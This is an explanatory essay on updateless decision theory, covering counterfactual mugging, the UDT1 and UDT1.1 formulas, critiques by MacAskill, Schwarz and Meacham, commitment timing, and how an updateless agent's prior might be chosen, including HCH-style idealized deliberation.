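# How updateless an agent should be, and whether idealized human deliberation could settle it

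## What it means for an agent to be updateless, and what is in dispute

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. On the usual view, an agent picks the act with the best expected result given everything it has learned. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) works out which complete plan would have looked best before it learned what it now knows, and carries out its part of that plan even when doing so leaves it worse off. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, published the first formal version in August 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence (the name UDT came later, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*). Philosophers had already proposed similar ideas. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) credits David Gauthier with arguing in 1994 that agents should choose among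 whole plans, and Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne with applying the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004. Even people who favour UDT's approach disagree about how updateless an agent should be.

### Counterfactual mugging

The usual test case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being that can foresee what anyone would do, has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Should the agent pay?

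Nesov designed the problem to exclude the easy reasons to pay. The agent will never see Omega again, so it has no reputation to earn. It cannot justify paying by appealing to parallel universes in which the coin fell the other way, because he stipulates that the coin lands tails in practically all of them. The agent also hears of the game only after the toss, too late to commit itself to paying. Had it known earlier, it could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, which would have made paying cheaper than refusing.

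Before the toss, the value of being an agent that pays is

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the value of being an agent that refuses is $0. After the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0. The payoffs are the same in both calculations. What has changed is the probability of heads, which has gone from one half to zero.

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before it receives the information in question. *Updating* means replacing those probabilities with ones conditional on what the agent has learned, and using the new ones to make decisions. A *policy* assigns an act to each situation the agent might observe. An *updateful* agent chooses each act using its current, updated probabilities, so it keeps its $100. An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that is best according to a fixed prior and follows it whatever it then learns,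 so it pays.

The two best-known decision theories are both updateful in their standard forms. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it would cause; under evidential decision theory, by how well things can be expected to go given that the agent performs it. Both kinds of agent refuse Omega when the coin lands tails, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked early enough. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* treats this conflict between earlier and later preferences as the fault UDT is meant to fix. According to LessWrong's page on counterfactual mugging, people generally agree that an agent able to commit itself in advance should do so, but they disagree about an agent that never had the opportunity.

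### The rule in symbols

Let *w* range over the possible worlds, let P(*w*) be the prior probability of a world, and let U(*w*, π) be the utility the agent gets in that world if it follows the policy π. The updateless agent adopts

π* = argmax_π Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π),

the policy with the highest prior-weighted utility, and on observing *o* it performs the act π*(*o*). In Nesov's problem there are two worlds, each with prior probability one half. If π is the policy of paying on tails, then U(tails, π) = −100 and U(heads, π) = 10,000, which gives the $4,950 again. The policy's value in the heads world depends on what the agent would do in the tails world, and everything peculiar about the problem comes from that.

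How could an act on tails make any difference to what happens on heads? Dai's answer was to treat the agent as a computation. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* he asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm S, which receives a string X holding all its memories and sense data and must return an output Y. A possible world is a program that may run S at various points. To settle what S returns on X is to settle it everywhere that S runs on X, inside Omega's forecast as much as inside the agent. Dai wrote the mugging as a short program with one branch that asks S for the $100 and another that pays out according to Omega's forecast of S. (His heads and tails are the reverse of Nesov's, which can confuse anyone reading the two side by side.)

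This works even if Omega is fallible. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability *q*, both for agents who would pay and for agents who would refuse. Before the toss, paying has an expected value of 5,000*q* − 50 and refusing has an expected value of 5,000(1 − *q*). At these stakes, paying is therefore better whenever *q* exceeds 0.505, which is only slightly better than chance.

Dai's first version, now called UDT1, takes the observation that has arrived and picks the single act with the highest expected utility by the prior, treating each situation separately. His later correction, UDT1.1, compares whole policies before it looks at the observation, picks the best one, and then performs the act which that policy assigns to the observation. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both. For UDT1 the quantity to maximize is

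EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where E is a complete history of all the worlds the agent cares about and M is the probability of that history if the agent returns Y on input X. For UDT1.1 it is

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E),

where *f* is a mapping from every possible input to an output, in other words a policy. This is slightly more general than the formula with π above, since the choice of policy may also alter how probable a history is.

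The correction matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. In an example from LessWrong, an experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen on seeing the other face, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Choosing $20 on both faces is worth $20, choosing $10 on both is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so a UDT1.1 agent always chooses $20. A UDT1 agent may choose $10. If it treats its choice on the other face as separate and gives probability *p* to having chosen $10 there, the expected value of choosing $10 is 10*p* dollars and that of choosing $20 is 20(1 − *p*) dollars. Whenever *p* is above two thirds, it chooses $10, and so does its simulated counterpart.

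Both versions define a best choice but give no practical way to find it. An agent that will see ten coin tosses and then choose between two acts has 1,024 possible observations and therefore 2^1,024 policies, a number with 309 digits. Dai was more troubled by *logical uncertainty*, which is an agent's uncertainty about facts that follow from what it already knows but that it has not computed, such as a distant digit of pi or the output of a long program. An agent needs some way to handle this uncertainty to judge what follows from its own algorithm returning one output instead of another. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities, and he called handling logical uncertainty an open problem.

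### An updateless agent still learns

An updateless agent can do different things in different circumstances, as one commenter under Nesov's post pointed out. Its policy maps observations to acts, and a good policy can be very sensitive to observations. The name "updateless" invites misreading, and the commenter was replying to someone who took the essence of UDT to be that an agent sets its policy once and must then disregard what it finds out.

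Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a logarithmic score, which is higher the more probability it gave to the actual outcome. The agent never revises its prior over the possible orders of drawing. It chooses the policy with the best average score across all of them, which is to state the number of red balls remaining divided by the total remaining. In Dai's sample run, the first two balls are red and the agent's first three predictions are 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375, the same numbers that an agent that updated after every draw would have given.

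The agreement has a simple explanation. Suppose that what the agent gets after observing *o* depends only on what it does after observing *o*. The value of a policy then splits into separate terms, one for each possible observation:

V(π) = Σ_o P(o) · E[U | o, π(o)].

Each term contains a different act, so the agent can maximize the terms one at a time, and the factor P(*o*) does not affect which act is best. Maximizing one term is what an updateful agent does after observing *o*. In counterfactual mugging, the terms cannot be maximized separately, because the agent's act on tails also appears in the term for heads. Most ordinary decisions are like the urn, and Soares and Fallenstein accordingly describe the two methods as often equivalent. They add that where the methods differ, selecting policies has the advantage, because an agent that does so can always act as if it had conditioned on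 its observations, while an agent that conditions on them cannot always do what the best policy requires.

Their own example involves blackmail. An AI trades on the stock market, and a researcher who has obtained its source code can predict it perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million within a day, and he will release it only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, an updateful agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that compares policies finds that a policy of paying if the virus is out costs it $100 million, while a policy of refusing costs it nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus if he predicts refusal. The updateless agent understands what seeing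 the virus would mean, but it keeps the same standard for comparing policies whatever it learns.

### Degrees of updatelessness

An agent can ignore some information in this sense and act on the rest. For example, a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, a being that asks for nothing and pays $10,000 to an agent that would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent once thought it equally likely that it would meet Omega or No-mega. It has now met Omega, and the coin has landed tails. When it compares policies, it might ignore both of these facts, one of them or neither.

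| Facts the agent sets aside | Value of paying Omega | Value of refusing | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −$100 | $0 | Refuses |
| How the coin landed | $4,950 | $0 | Pays |
| How the coin landed, and which being turned up | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuses |

So an agent that sets aside more information does not always become more inclined to pay. The last row also depends on the even odds. If the prior probability of meeting No-mega is *p*, paying is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so the agent pays if *p* is below about one third.

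One reply in the discussion was that when Omega is standing in front of the agent, the probability that Omega exists is about 1, while No-mega is still next to impossible. That is a natural thing to think, but an agent that gets there by updating on who turned up, while declining to update on the coin, needs some reason for treating the two facts differently. (It could instead have thought No-mega very improbable from the start. Then the prior is doing the work.)

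Updateless agents also don't all fall on a single scale. In a variant described on LessWrong's page on the problem, Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi instead of a coin toss, with odd counting as heads and even as tails. One agent might set aside the results of coin tosses but act on everything it can calculate, while another might do the opposite. It isn't obvious that either is more updateless than the other.

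### The choices still to be made

Someone designing an agent, or judging a design, therefore has several questions to settle, beginning with whether the agent should be updateless at all. A person can find the blackmail case persuasive without being committed to paying Omega. LessWrong distinguishes "all-upside" cases, where the updateless agent does better in the situation it is actually in, from "mixed-upside" cases, where some of the benefit goes to other possible versions of the agent. Refusing the blackmailer looks close to all-upside, since an agent that would refuse keeps its money. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, and most of the philosophical argument is about whether it can be rational to pay for a gain that only a counterfactual self would have received.

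An updateless agent needs a prior, and the one-third threshold above shows how much can depend on a probability that no one has an evident way to set. It also needs a boundary between the facts it may update on and the facts it sets aside, and the designer has to decide whether mathematical facts fall on the same side as coin tosses.

When to commit is a further choice, even for agents that are not updateless. Suppose Omega makes its forecast by scanning the agent and running the copy. On LessWrong's account, a causal decision theorist that can commit before the scan will agree to pay, because its commitment then affects what the copy does. If the offer comes after the scan but before the coin is revealed, the same agent refuses, although the odds of heads are still even. An evidential decision theorist that thinks its choice is correlated with the copy's will agree at any time until it sees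 the coin. Such cases favour committing early. But an agent that commits early does so with less information, and when several agents each gain by committing before the others, they may all be under pressure to commit before they have thought it through (a *commitment race*).

Another question is how much room an agent should leave to revise its commitments. *Lock-in* occurs when an agent can no longer revise a commitment that turns out to have been a mistake. Some mistakes come from never having thought of a possibility. For example, an agent might settle its policy for meeting Omega and only later conceive of No-mega. Because its prior left out No-mega, the agent could not have weighed that possibility correctly when it chose its policy, and the rule in symbols above does not specify what it should do once it conceives of No-mega.

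### Why anyone would ask idealized deliberators

None of these choices has an agreed answer. In a later essay, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai listed the main problems he had hoped to solve and called most of them "wide open". He wrote that he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical questions get answered. Leaving these choices to a capable AI may not settle them, because the AI would judge any replacement for its decision rule by the rule it already has. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a self-modifying agent that starts with causal decision theory would fix how it handles predictions that others make after the change, but would still do badly against predictions made from its earlier source code.

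Another proposal is to adopt whatever answer people would reach through *idealized deliberation*, that is, under much better conditions for thinking, with far more time and help than they actually have. *HCH* is one attempt to specify this process exactly. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano coined the name, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a limited time, perhaps a day, to answer a question. She may break it into smaller questions and give each to a copy of herself, who also has a day and may consult further copies, and so on. One copy might work through the blackmail case while another looks for priors under which paying Omega goes badly, and the original person uses what they report to write her answer. No one could carry this out with real people, but HCH defines an answer, the one this process would give, and an AI could try to estimate that answer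 and act on it. The appeal for updatelessness is that developers could then build an AI without first settling the prior, the boundary or the timing themselves, and without leaving those choices to whatever decision rule the AI started with.

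## Deciding whether to pay after the coin has gone against you

The designer of an agent has to decide first whether the agent should be updateless at all. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent pays Omega $100 after the coin lands tails, even though it knows that it will get nothing in return.

A causal decision theorist refuses. Paying would cost it $100 and have no other effect, because the toss is over and the $10,000 was only on offer if the coin landed heads. An evidential decision theorist also counts correlations that aren't causal, so it cooperates with predictors in some problems where a causal decision theorist won't. It still refuses here, because it already gives heads a probability of zero, and learning that it is about to pay can't raise that. An updateless agent pays, because it still goes by the prior.

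LessWrong's old wiki page on counterfactual mugging gives the same three answers. It also records an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, that an agent should pay if Omega will keep coming back, because paying today improves its chance of getting $10,000 next time. Even a causal decision theorist could accept that argument, but it doesn't apply to Nesov's problem, where Omega offers the deal only once.

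### How accurate the predictor has to be

The figure of $4,950 assumes that Omega never makes a mistake, but at these stakes any accuracy above 50.5% is enough to make paying the better policy. The threshold depends on the ratio of the cost to the prize. Let *p* be the probability that Omega forecasts correctly, for payers and refusers alike, *C* the cost of paying and *R* the prize. Before the toss, paying is worth (*pR* − *C*)/2 and refusing is worth (1 − *p*)*R*/2, so paying is better when *p* > 1/2 + *C*/(2*R*). A prize of $1,000 would raise the threshold to 55%, and a prize of $200 would raise it to 75%. If Omega is better at predicting one kind of agent than the other, paying is better when a payer's chance of getting the prize after a winning toss exceeds a refuser's by more than *C*/*R*, which is one percentage point at the original stakes. Paying would therefore still be better if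 Omega rewarded 60% of payers and 58% of refusers.

The threshold applies only where a change of policy would change Omega's forecast. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that a predictor can beat chance without examining how anyone decides. It might know only that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. If Omega works like that, an English refuser who becomes a payer is still English, so Omega's forecast doesn't change.

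None of this moves an agent that updates. Once it knows the coin landed tails, paying costs $100 whether *p* is 0.505 or 1.

### What an agent would have wanted before the toss

Before the toss, any of these agents should be willing to spend up to $4,950 on a contract that forces it to pay on tails, provided it can sign in time to affect Omega's forecast. This is odd, because the contract only makes the agent hand over $100, which it could do without a contract.

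In the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, one commenter said that if you want to be the sort of person who does something in a given situation, you had better do it when the situation comes up. Another gave an everyday version of the problem. While you are out, your friend Bob spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a lottery, knowing that one of them wins $10,000, and his ticket loses. Several people thought you owed him the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that Bob is a friend, and repaying him keeps the friendship going and encourages him to do the same again. Nothing in the example suggested that he would have withheld the winnings from someone unwilling to repay him. So a good part of the feeling that you should pay Bob comes from features that Nesov excluded from his thought experiment.

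Philosophers who study sequences of choices distinguish two ways of handling a plan that one will later want to drop. A *sophisticated* chooser first works out what it will do at the last choice, then plans around that. A *resolute* chooser picks the best plan and carries it out, even if its later self, judging afresh, would prefer something else. Suppose both hear of Omega's game a day before the toss. The sophisticated chooser foresees that it will refuse to pay on tails, concludes that a plan to pay isn't available to it, and plans to refuse. The resolute chooser plans to pay on tails and does so if the coin lands that way.

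The distinction bears on the conflict between earlier and later preferences that UDT is meant to resolve. In an exchange with Dai, Sylvester Kollin objected that an agent can refuse to pay Omega without being inconsistent over time. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it never abandons a plan it has made and begun to carry out. A sophisticated chooser refuses to pay but is still dynamically consistent, because it never planned to pay.

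Dai took the definition as given but proposed testing instead whether an agent that could modify itself to use any decision theory would keep the one it has. He called this property *self-endorsement* and argued that sophisticated choice seems to lack it, because before learning how the coin landed, a sophisticated chooser would turn itself into an agent that pays if it could. The argument is informal, though researchers have looked for theorems of this kind. Kollin agreed that sophisticated choice might undermine itself, but thought the answer could depend on how one interprets sophistication and resoluteness.

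Whether a sophisticated chooser is dynamically consistent depends largely on the test. Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic decision theorist, formulates a stronger version of dynamic consistency in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, on which a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out. A sophisticated chooser fails this version, since it would choose in advance to pay if it could be sure of following through, but refuses once the coin has gone against it. A defender of refusing can ask, as Kollin also did, why failing should count against a theory. If an unstable theory is by definition one that sometimes recommends a different act from its resolute counterpart, then calling instability a fault assumes that resolute choice is right.

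Self-endorsement is harder to dismiss, as an older literature on the same idea helps to show. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, borrows Brian Skyrms's notion of a *self-recommending* decision rule, one that is among the best rules to follow by its own standards. He allows that a good rule needn't recommend itself to every agent, since an agent who expects to forget something, acquire different values or give in to temptation has reason to want its later self to follow some other rule. He therefore considers only agents who will update properly, keep their values and stick to the rule. Evidential decision theory isn't self-recommending even for these agents. In one of his cases, a transparent box holds $1,000, and a second transparent box holds $1 million only if a highly reliable predictor expects the agent to take the second box alone. An evidential decision theorist takes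 both boxes whatever it sees, and so usually leaves with $1,000. By its own standards, it would have done better to be someone who takes only the second box.

Likewise, the agent that refuses Omega disagrees with its earlier self even though it has forgotten nothing, still wants what it always wanted, and has updated correctly on the coin.

Yet the argument concerns only the rule an agent would pick before the toss. An updateful agent that has already seen tails would pick a rule that pays in every future mugging but refuses in this one. Nesov's agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it never looked ahead to this mugging and approved of paying. Resolute choice, which McClennen defended in a 1990 book, has the same limitation. Nesov's agent adopted no plan, and McClennen, as Meacham notes, has in mind agents who adopted one earlier.

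Meacham closes the gap with his own rule, which he reaches by way of Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's defence of the standard theories. They imagine Satan cutting an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offering them to Eve one by one, all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. One more piece always looks like a gain, so she takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had taken none. She could have avoided this if she had been able to bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces. They conclude that nothing is wrong with standard decision theory, and that rational agents who can't bind themselves are simply open to exploitation in situations like Eve's. The same defence would apply to an agent that refuses to pay Omega.

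Meacham rejects it. A problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, and her doing well there is no answer to her doing badly here. He grants that one couldn't blame a theory for the loss if every theory suffered it, but he can write down a theory that doesn't. *Cohesive decision theory* directs an agent to follow the strategy *S* with the highest value of

CoEU(*S*) = Σ_w ic(*w* : *S*) · iu(*w*),

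where ic and iu are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities, and ic(*w* : *S*) is the initial probability of the world *w* on the supposition that the agent follows *S*. On the evidential reading of that supposition, Nesov's numbers give $4,950 for paying. The agent needs no earlier plan, no promise to itself and no willpower. It does now whatever it would have bound itself to do.

Several people have asked Meacham why an agent should care what looked reasonable by its initial probabilities when it now has better ones. He answers that this complaint begs the question if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by one's current probabilities, since that is the theory in dispute. He thinks a decision theory is justified by how well its recommendations match intuition. That seems fair, but it makes the mugging an awkward case for him, because intuitions about it are divided and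 change with the stakes. In the comments on Nesov's post, one person had Omega ask for fifteen murders instead of the $100. Another said he would commit them, and a third said he would sooner believe he had gone insane than that Omega had made the offer.

### When Omega asks on both faces

In a variant that some call the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, refusing costs the agent money in the world it is actually in. Omega tosses the coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. It then pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed over $100 had the coin landed the other way. If Omega never makes a mistake, the four possible policies have these payoffs:

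| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average before the toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that sees tails and treats what it would do on heads as fixed finds that paying leaves it $100 worse off, whatever it would do on heads. If it sees heads, it reasons the same way about tails. It therefore refuses in both cases and ends up with nothing. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, so the refuser can't object here that payers gain only in a world that doesn't exist.

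This is good evidence against one principle that a refuser might rely on, that an agent should never give weight to what it would have done had it observed something else. It is weaker evidence for paying in Nesov's problem. A payer in the symmetric game is better off however the coin lands, but a payer in Nesov's game who sees tails is $100 poorer. Someone could pay in the first and refuse in the second because only the first brings in actual money. That position follows a principle, which is to depart from updating only when doing so makes the agent better off in the actual world, although critics call it an unprincipled fudge.

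Evidential decision theorists may also escape the trap without becoming updateless. An agent that thinks it will behave the same way on both faces can treat its paying on tails as evidence that it would have paid on heads, and so expect the $10,000. One proposed fix has Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that the agent can no longer assume the two requests are alike. Always paying then yields $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails. But an agent might still expect to reason the same way about both prices, in which case its paying on one face would still be evidence that it would have paid on the other.

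### The case for keeping the $100

Nesov didn't claim to know the answer. He ended his post by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is "an example of winning". The question was somewhat pointed on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had taught that a rational agent cares about winning and should drop any habit of reasoning that gets in the way. An agent that has seen tails, for example, can keep its $100 by dropping the habit of consulting its prior.

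Some defenders of paying reply that Omega might make its forecast by simulating the agent, so the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. If it is, paying would get the real agent $10,000. If the agent gives probability *s* to being the simulation and wants the original to have the money, the expected value of paying is 10,000*s* − 100(1 − *s*) dollars, which is positive when *s* exceeds about 0.0099. This calculation is updateful. The argument fails if Omega can forecast without running anything that could wonder whether it is real. When a reader raised a similar idea about a blackmail case, Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical.

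Schwarz had refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) write that an agent following this theory chooses the output of its decision function that would have the best outcome, whereas an agent following causal decision theory chooses the physical act that would. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers a man who can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz asks, "How is that even relevant?", because the man is already being blackmailed. He admits that neither he nor his opponents can prove their judgements from neutral premises.

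Schwarz does challenge the claim that such agents do better, which depends on how one measures. If we compare agents that face the same choice, the one that pays the blackmailer does far better. If we also count how often each kind of agent gets into trouble, the one that refuses may do better. Schwarz prefers the first comparison, made across many problems regardless of how they arose, though he again concedes that he can't show it is the right one.

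The first comparison clearly favours keeping the $100, and the second helps payers less than one might expect. If Omega plays with 1,000 payers and tosses a separate coin for each, about 500 lose $100 and about 500 win $10,000, so the group gains around $4,950,000. A refuser then faces the question that Gibbard and Harper attribute to critics of causal decision theory: "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" But if Omega tosses one coin for everybody and it lands tails, every payer loses $100 and nobody wins the $10,000. Nesov's stipulation that the coin lands tails in practically all parallel worlds makes his problem more like this single-coin game.

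MacAskill's objection starts from a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. An agent that is certain what state the world is in, and what each act would bring, should choose the act that brings the most. An agent that has seen tails has this certainty, so by this principle it should keep the money. MacAskill illustrates the principle with a case in which an agent must take one of two boxes. The agent can see that Left contains a bomb, which will burn it to death if it takes that box, and that Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in Left because she forecast that the agent would take Right, and she is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take Left. A policy of taking Left carries a 1 in 10^24 chance of burning, and a policy of taking Right costs $100 for certain, so Left is the better policy unless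 burning to death is at least as bad as losing $10^26.

How strongly the case counts against updatelessness depends on a question one commenter raised, which is what the simulated agent saw when the predictor ran its simulation. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, then an agent can take Left when Left is empty and Right when it isn't, and the updateless policy no longer leads to the fire. The conflict remains only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too.

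Abram Demski, who had commented on MacAskill's draft, still defended the verdict. He argued that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it. The bomb problem includes a predictor who could have left the box empty, so one should judge the agent's policy by the probabilities that the whole problem implies. He also answered one of MacAskill's side objections, that an agent judging by its prior would eat an avocado sandwich even after learning that it prefers hummus. The policy of eating whichever sandwich it turns out to prefer has a higher expected value under the prior than always eating avocado.

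Demski's rule about stating problems gives the updateless agent a reason to think that Guaranteed Payoffs leaves out too much. It doesn't refute the principle, since someone who accepts it will think that what it leaves out is irrelevant. The mugging is also harder for Demski's side in one respect, because agents disposed to pay Omega can expect to lose their $100 half the time, whereas agents disposed to take Left almost never see a bomb.

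MacAskill also distinguishes the right act from the right sort of agent to be, and this distinction offers a better hope of agreement. A causal decision theorist can assess both acts and kinds of agent by their effects. It may be right to become someone who keeps promises and cooperates with others, even if breaking a promise would be the right act on some particular occasion. By the same reasoning, one could hold that an agent should be the sort that pays, but that its payment on tails is still irrational.

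This concession matters a great deal to a designer, who has to choose which agent to build before the coins it will meet have landed. Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to ask what an engineer should build to get the most utility over a lifetime, but he warns that the answer depends on the environment, since someone might set out to punish agents that use functional decision theory. A critic revived this point in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026), imagining a government that tortures everyone who believes in the theory. A respondent replied that one can invent such a punishment for any theory, and that such tests are unfair. The mugging isn't unfair in this way, because Omega rewards any agent that would pay, whatever its reasons. So if an agent is likely to meet predictors of this kind, and unlikely to meet ones that reward refusal, all these writers could agree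 on building an agent that pays.

The two sides would still disagree about whether the agent's act on tails is rational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate as being at an impasse, with neither side willing to give up its intuitions. It also mentions a common explanation, which is that LessWrong's decision theorists and academics are attempting different things.

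### Whether payers simply care about the heads world

Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants, which is another way to get the benefits of firmness without a new decision theory. A proud man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than submit can refuse to pay and still maximize utility in the ordinary way. Could paying Omega be understood the same way, as the act of an agent that cares what happens in worlds that didn't come about?

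Suppose an agent knows that the coin landed tails but values a dollar in the heads world *k* times as much as a dollar in its own. Paying is then worth 10,000*k* − 100, so the agent pays if *k* is above 0.01. If *k* is 1, it ranks paying and refusing as an updateless agent does. So an agent can pay without being confused about how the coin landed.

But caring about the heads world isn't enough to make an agent pay. A causal decision theorist might care deeply about that world and still refuse, because nothing it does on tails causes Omega to pay anyone there. To pay, the agent must also accept a claim about decision theory, that the forecast in the heads world depends on its choice in this one. A payer also doesn't have to start out caring about the heads world. Before the toss, a thoroughly selfish agent would sign the contract too, since it doesn't yet know which world it will be in.

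The weights cause more trouble. If the fair coin is replaced with one that lands heads once in 200 tosses, the expected value of paying under the prior is 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50, so an updateless agent refuses. An agent that cares equally about both worlds (*k* = 1) still pays, because it has learned that the coin landed tails and no longer weights the worlds by their prior odds. To bring the two agents back into line, one has to set *k* to the prior odds of heads, 0.005/0.995, and change it again for every new coin. Ordinary concern for others doesn't vary with a coin's odds in this way. If the weight comes only from the prior, then "the payer cares about the heads world" just restates the updateless rule and can't explain why anyone should follow it.

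On this reading, a refuser rejects the utility function in Dai's formula, which ranges over whole worlds and gives no special place to the agent's own. Many people want money for themselves in the world they are in, and once they see tails, they stop caring what a counterpart would have won. An updateless agent keeps the weights it had before the toss. It needs a reason to trust them after learning more, and concern for other worlds doesn't provide one.

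## Choosing the prior from which the agent commits

An updateless agent keeps the weights it gave to the possible worlds before it learned anything, so a great deal depends on what those weights were. Let *h* be the prior probability of heads. In counterfactual mugging, paying is worth

10,000*h* − 100(1 − *h*) = 10,100*h* − 100

dollars and refusing is worth nothing. The agent should therefore pay only if *h* is above 1/101, which is just under 1%. A fair coin passes easily. But over its life an agent may hold several different probabilities for the same event, and any of them could serve as the prior.

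### When to freeze the prior

Suppose the agent starts by giving heads a probability of one half. Someone who has glimpsed the coin, and is right 99.5% of the time, then tells it that the coin landed tails, which lowers the probability of heads to 0.5%. If the agent fixed its prior before hearing this, it values paying at $4,950. If it fixed its prior afterwards, it values paying at −$49.50 and should refuse. In either case, the agent knows for certain that the coin landed tails by the time Omega asks for the money. Choosing when to fix the prior is therefore one way of choosing the prior.

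The moment doesn't always matter, because a policy can respond to the report. Imagine that when the coin lands heads, Omega works out what the agent would do on tails having heard the same report. Paying after a report of tails then contributes

0.5 × 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.5 × 0.995 × $100 = −$24.75

to the early agent's total, so it refuses too. The two agents differ if Omega instead works out what would have happened had the coin landed tails, including the report the agent would probably have heard. In that case, a policy of paying whatever the report is worth $4,950 by the early prior, and only the late agent refuses.

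MBlume, a LessWrong user, raised the problem of which date's probability to use in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009). An urn holds one marble, either red or blue. If it is blue, Omega asks you for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, Omega gives you 1,000 units, provided you would have paid had it been blue. You have spent years trying to work out the colour, and your estimate has gone up and down. Without your knowledge, others have been running a prediction market on the marble, and Omega now shows you a chart of the prices. Which of your estimates or the market's prices should you use to decide whether to pay?

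With equal stakes, paying is worth 1,000(2*r* − 1) units, where *r* is the prior probability of red. Someone who put red at 0.6 when she was twenty, 0.3 at thirty and 0.55 at forty would value paying at 200, −400 and 100 units respectively. The updateless rule doesn't specify which of these priors she should use.

One commenter suggested using all available information, as one would with any other question about a marble. That can't be right for someone who pays in Nesov's problem, since her information now includes the colour. Another commenter replied that she needs the probability given the facts that set the game up, leaving out the fact that Omega is now asking her to pay. He also mentioned that hindsight bias raises the same question in legal practice. A court deciding whether a risk was reasonable must try to ignore how badly it turned out. But the court can go back to an obvious date,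 when the defendant took the risk. Nesov's agent did nothing before the toss, so she has no such date.

### Where the prior might come from

The most literal choice is the set of probabilities the agent had when it began, which Meacham's cohesive decision theory uses. This fits the argument from self-endorsement, since an agent that could rewrite itself would have reason to do so as early as possible. It also stops the agent from later choosing whichever date's probabilities suit it. The drawback is that an agent knows least at the start, and few adults would want to be bound by the policy that looked best to them at age six.

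Discussions of decision problems usually hide this drawback by assuming that the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the problem, as Abram Demski points out in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024). They treat the agent as though someone had created it with exactly the right beliefs and put it straight in front of Omega. A real agent would have to learn over time that predictors exist, that this one is honest and that it tosses fair coins. Its prior would probably include none of these beliefs.

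Evolution may have already given people sensible first beliefs. Dai argues in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) that if we can trust a prior that comes from our genes, it must be because evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating. That prior would then be the result of updating from an earlier one, and we would still have to ask where the earlier one came from.

An agent that must learn nearly everything needs a prior that gives some weight to nearly every possibility. The standard example is Ray Solomonoff's prior. It assigns each world the probability that a computer able to run any program would print that world's history if fed binary digits chosen by tossing a fair coin. Any particular program of *n* digits comes up with probability 2^−*n*, so adding ten digits to a program's length divides its probability by 1,024. A world that a short program can generate therefore gets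 far more weight than one that needs a long program. No one can calculate this prior exactly, but it gives some weight to every world that a computer could generate, so an agent that starts with it and updates can eventually learn to predict any of them.

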